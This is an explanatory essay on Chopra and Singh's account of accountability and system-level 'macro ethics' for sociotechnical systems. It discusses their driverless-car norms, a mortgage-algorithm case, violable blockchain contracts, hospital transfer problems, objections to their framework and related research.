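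Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, argue that such dilemmas may be interesting but do not lead to productive research. Philosophers have debated them for centuries without agreeing, and many of their proposed principles conflict. Some researchers had suggested surveying the public instead, but Chopra and Singh call such surveys little more than "parlor games". They also doubt that a machine could work out all the consequences of its actions, as some principles would require. They point out that driving schools teach people to keep their hands on the wheel and stay off the phone rather than teaching grand dilemmas.

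That describes ordinary driving well, but a learner already has some moral sense before her first lesson, whereas a car's software has only what its designers have given it.

Chopra and Singh attribute to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky the principle that an AI may do anything that causes no harm to humans. They object that nobody has defined harm, let alone shown how to compute it. But the wording they quote does not appear in the version of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), hosted by Yudkowsky's institute. There, Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss how engineers could specify safe behaviour for an AI that works in situations they never foresaw. They suggest specifying it by consequences, for example by requiring that an action's consequence not be harmful to humans. They add that this works only if the AI itself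 predicts the distant effects of its actions, so they had already drawn attention to the difficulty.

### Judging the system

Chopra and Singh propose asking whether the system around an agent is ethical. In Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, Jean Valjean steals a loaf of bread to feed his sister's family. Stealing is wrong, but so is letting them starve. Chopra and Singh fault the novel's French society for leaving him no acceptable choice, and don't judge Valjean himself. In his 2020 slides, *Autonomous Agents and Ethical Multiagent Systems*, Singh lists speeding to a hospital and falsifying a pre-existing medical condition as similar cases.

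To judge a system, they distinguish its values, norms and outcomes. In their example of driverless cars, the people involved value safety, privacy and fast journeys, among other things, and agree on norms to promote these values. For instance, an owner may not use a car without a certificate of roadworthiness. The manufacturer commits to fitting a device that safely disables the car after an hour of uncertified driving, and the owner has the power to override the device by declaring an emergency. The outcomes are the events that then occur.

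People can follow every norm and still produce a bad outcome. Suppose the manufacturer may record how the car operates but may not share the data without consent. If it listens to passengers' conversations and uses them to target advertisements, it intrudes on their privacy without breaking any specified norm.

The people involved deal with such gaps through governance. They design the norms, check whether everyone behaves as expected, and revise the norms based on what happens. For example, if one car model handles an unforeseen situation unusually well, they might add the relevant part of its method to the safety standards.

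Chopra and Singh then define a system as ethical at a given time, relative to a given set of values, if and only if its outcomes align with those values at that time. (This sense of "align" is unrelated to the commitment alignment of Chopra's dissertation.) The values can be the system's own or another system's, so two societies may each be ethical by their own values and unethical by the other's. A system can also stop being ethical if its governance fails to keep up.

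Under this definition, a system's outcomes determine whether it is ethical, but Chopra and Singh expect agents to make decisions by the system's norms, which they call its ethics "for all practical purposes". An agent can therefore follow all of a system's norms even when the system is unethical.

### The mortgage algorithm

They illustrate this with a case from Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter, in which a bank uses a machine-learning program to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. The program isn't given the applicants' race, yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. In a test with ten people who seem equally qualified, the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. One possible reason is that it uses the addresses of people who have lived in poor areas. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that such programs should be open to inspection and predictable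 to the people they affect.

Chopra and Singh consider a case in which a regulator calls on a lender to explain results that it thinks look discriminatory. The regulator finds that the lender used no criterion related to ethnicity, broke no fair-lending norm, did not foresee the result and was not negligent, so it clears the lender of wrongdoing.

The lender was still accountable because it was subject to the norms and the regulator had the standing to demand an explanation. Blame is a separate judgment that the regulator could make only after hearing that explanation. As in the kettle purchase, the program itself was not accountable.

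The regulator can then change the norms. If it finds the outcome unacceptable, it can propose a stricter rule against discrimination that closes the loophole, and the lender must then modify its program or risk breaking the rule. The regulator can also propose that lenders monitor their results and report them every quarter. If it is still unsure about the outcome, it can propose the monitoring alone. If it finds the outcome acceptable, the lender can carry on as before.

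This is a useful answer to the claim that nobody is responsible for what a learning program does. It is less useful to the people already refused a mortgage, whom Chopra and Singh do not discuss further. The lender may also be unable to fix its program without finding out why it rejects good applicants, so it would still need a program that can be inspected, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky want. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also say that it matters to be able to find the person responsible when an AI fails, so their view is closer to Chopra and Singh's than the 2018 paper implies.

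### Why records and penalties are not accountability

Computer scientists have often treated accountability as traceability, the ability to establish who did what. Chopra and Singh consider traceability helpful but neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. A patient can hold a hospital accountable for a leak of her records even if nobody can trace the attacker. Conversely, if Alice gets Bob to break a rule for her, she is still accountable, even though a perfect record of Bob's actions may not show her involvement.

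They do require some openness. In an earlier paper, *The Thing Itself Speaks* (2014), Chopra and Singh say that accountability is meaningless if the party owed an explanation cannot observe the thing in question. The patient must be able to learn that her records leaked, though she doesn't need to know who took them.

Other researchers have defined accountability as the penalty for failing to act as expected. Chopra and Singh attribute this view to Joan Feigenbaum and colleagues and, in the 2018 paper, also to Vincent Conitzer and colleagues. Chopra and Singh give the counterexample of a nurse who may not give a patient a controlled drug without a doctor's prescription, and who loses his bonus if he does. If accountability were only the penalty, he could give the drug, lose the bonus and owe nobody an explanation. The rule would in effect have become "don't do this, or else pay". If the patient's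 heart is stopping and the nurse knows that nobody will punish him for giving the drug, he is still accountable for giving it, and the hospital might reward him if he saves the patient.

In *Computational Governance and Violable Contracts for Blockchain Applications*, Singh and Chopra (2020) build this room for justified violations into software. They criticise smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out an agreement automatically, so that no party can override it. Their example is the DAO, an investment fund run by such a program. Attackers exploited a flaw to take about $50 million. The blockchain's users reversed the theft by agreeing to abandon part of its record, but also lost legitimate transactions. Singh and Chopra conclude that people had to step in anyway, without an agreed procedure.

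They propose an alternative called a compact, a set of norms that software checks but does not enforce. In one example, a nurse shares a patient's data outside the care team without consent. The software reports a violation, which commits the medical system to investigating within 30 days. If the patient was in an emergency and unable to consent, the investigators might clear the nurse and even reward him. In another example, a holiday flat's rules forbid overnight visitors, but the adult guests end up in hospital and hire a babysitter for their children. A program that locked the babysitter out would do more harm than the violation.

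Singh and Chopra built a prototype on the blockchain platform Corda, showing that software can detect violations from recorded events. Whether the investigators would be fair, or would investigate at all, depends on the organisation.

### A hospital's missing promises

The 2014 paper also applied accountability to a real organisation. According to Lancaster University's publication list, the workshop proceedings included only an extended abstract, but the full paper is available online. Chopra and Singh present a revised version in *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems* (2021). They start from expectations, such as a custom that the last person to leave a room turns off the lights. If the organisation recognises the expectation as legitimate, it becomes a norm, and others can call on the last person out to explain why the lights are still on.

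For each kind of norm, they specify who must answer to whom:

| Norm | Who is accountable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Practical commitment | The party that promises a result | A seller promises to send goods if the buyer pays |
| Dialectical commitment | The party that vouches for a fact | A nurse who calls an emergency code vouches that the patient is in cardiac arrest |
| Authorisation | The party that gives permission | A factory owner allows a client to visit, and must answer to her if she can't get in |
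| Prohibition | The party under the restriction | An employee may not reveal the employer's secrets |
| Power | The party that grants it | A senior radiologist lets a junior colleague issue a diagnosis |

Chopra and Singh apply these norms to Joanna Abraham and Madhu Reddy's 2010 study of a 501-bed teaching hospital with 50,000 emergency visits a year. Abraham and Reddy examined how patients moved from the emergency department to the neurosciences department, while a third department, Inpatient Access, assigned the beds. Chopra and Singh list ten problems from the study. They regard these as signs of ethical failure as well as inefficiency, because staff had reasons to hide free beds or send patients unannounced, which could put patients at risk.

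One problem was that nurses had to keep checking the records software to learn whether a doctor had ordered a transfer. Sometimes they found out only when Inpatient Access told them a bed was ready. Chopra and Singh propose that the IT operator commit to notifying departments of new orders, which means configuring the software to do so.

Nurses also failed to report free beds, sometimes because a report near the end of a shift meant an hour of cumbersome work. Here the neurosciences department would commit to the hospital to report each bed as soon as it became free. This solution looks weaker, because the departments were already supposed to report free beds and a more explicit duty does not remove the hour of work.

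In a third problem, patients arrived from the emergency department with incomplete laboratory work. In 2014 Chopra and Singh wanted the emergency department to promise the receiving departments a complete report, and the hospital to promise to monitor workloads. By 2021 they wanted the emergency department to promise the patient the laboratory work itself, and staff to have the power to decline work beyond their capacity. Both versions are reasonable, but they came from applying the same method to the same problem. The method evidently doesn't determine who should owe what to whom, but makes that decision explicit once someone has made it.

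Chopra and Singh worked from the published study and did not test their remedies in the hospital. They acknowledge that all ten problems might still occur even with these remedies, because nobody can force independent people to do what they should. They claim only that people would better understand what others expect of them, and that managers could analyse failures more systematically.

### Three objections

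None of the following objections comes from a published critique of the 2018 paper. The replies draw on Chopra and Singh's writings, which were not written in response to these objections.

By the 2018 definition, a slave society could count as ethical from the slaveholders' point of view if its outcomes matched their values. Chopra and Singh could reply that the same society is unethical by almost any other set of values, and that they never said all values were equally good. They also want designers to ask whether they have identified and consulted everyone with a stake, which would include the slaves. But the definition can be used only to judge whether a system lives up to a set of values, not whether anyone should hold them, and Chopra and Singh give no way to decide whose values should prevail when the parties disagree.

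Accountability can also come too late, as when a driverless car has already killed someone. Bostrom and Yudkowsky consider AI that might cause human extinction, after which nobody would be left to ask for an explanation. Chopra and Singh could point out that norms guide people before any harm occurs, and that some of their norms are preventive, like the device that disables an uncertified car. They also accept that a real system needs some restrictions built into its machines alongside norms that people can break. They call the choice between the two a crucial challenge but don't say how to make it, and this is the largest gap in their account of harms that nobody can undo. In the 2021 paper they say that only social sanctions can enforce a prohibition, which is hard to reconcile with the device in the car.

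The third difficulty is measuring whether outcomes align with values, as the definition requires. It gives no scale for either and no threshold for how closely they must align. A faster road network with slightly more deaths might count as better or worse, depending on how people weigh speed against safety. Chopra and Singh suggest software that would find patterns in what people do, compare them with the norms and help connect outcomes to values. People would then argue about and vote on what to change. In 2018 these tools were proposals for future research.

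Later work supports the concern about measurement. In *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020) argue that asking people directly which values they prefer is likely to be futile. They cite an experiment in which people's answers to hypothetical trolley problems did not predict how they behaved in a real one. Preferences also depend on context. In their example, a visually impaired man lets his agent photograph his surroundings and send the pictures to friends when he travels, because he puts safety above privacy. When a trusted friend is with him, he doesn't need to give up privacy. The researchers want agents to learn such preferences by watching what people do and approve of. That might work better than a survey, but it would require a lot of surveillance in a system that is supposed to respect privacy.

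### What is left for machine ethics

Even with better norms, the machine still has to be designed well. According to Chopra and Singh, Louise Dennis and colleagues (2016) provide a language for stating and ranking ethical requirements, and techniques for verifying that an agent always selects the most ethical plan. This work could help people know beforehand whether a car's software will respect the norms, a problem the 2018 paper leaves open. The norms could supply some of the requirements to verify.

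Chopra and Singh call research on the design of individual agents worthwhile but too narrow. Murukannaiah and colleagues, including Singh, are more positive. They describe a later method of verifying robots' ethical reasoning, which Dennis helped develop, as a leading approach that could advance their own research. It therefore makes more sense to treat the two lines of work as complementary than to choose between them.

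### Who has taken up the idea

Murukannaiah and colleagues also add "ethical postures" to the framework, such as aiming for the greatest total welfare or for the least inequality in how well a system satisfies people's preferences. These postures give designers a way to handle conflicting values, but they bring back the competing moral principles that Chopra and Singh had hoped to avoid. The two groups also disagree about who takes part in a system. Murukannaiah and colleagues say that a patient in a hospital transfer is generally not a principal, because she makes no decisions in it. In 2021 Chopra and Singh deliberately treated her as one, so that the departments would owe duties to her directly.

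By then Chopra and Singh were calling their subject "macro ethics", as opposed to the "micro ethics" of individual agents' decisions. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Macro Ethics for Governing Equitable Sociotechnical Systems*, adopt the term and the focus on governance. But they argue that dilemmas still arise when norms conflict or when someone misjudges people's values. They want systematic ways to resolve these dilemmas with ethical principles, including some that AI researchers have not yet used. Their argument gives reason to doubt the 2018 paper's claim that a focus on social systems avoids the difficult problems of ethics, since a car's designers still need some way to choose when two norms require it to do different things.

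These follow-up papers come largely from people close to Singh. Ajmeri wrote his doctoral dissertation under him, and Singh's slides list Murukannaiah as another former student.

In an older Lancaster University profile, Chopra names ethical AI as one application of his approach, alongside security, blockchains and networks of connected devices. In 2025 he argued for protocols to a web-standards community group on autonomous agents, focusing mainly on engineering. Chopra (2025) recommended protocols that give messages a formal meaning, partly because this helps agents make intelligent decisions. In a talk to the group that August, *Agentic AI Needs Interaction-Oriented Programming*, Chopra and Singh (2025) discussed the popular frameworks that organise language-model agents as steps in a workflow.
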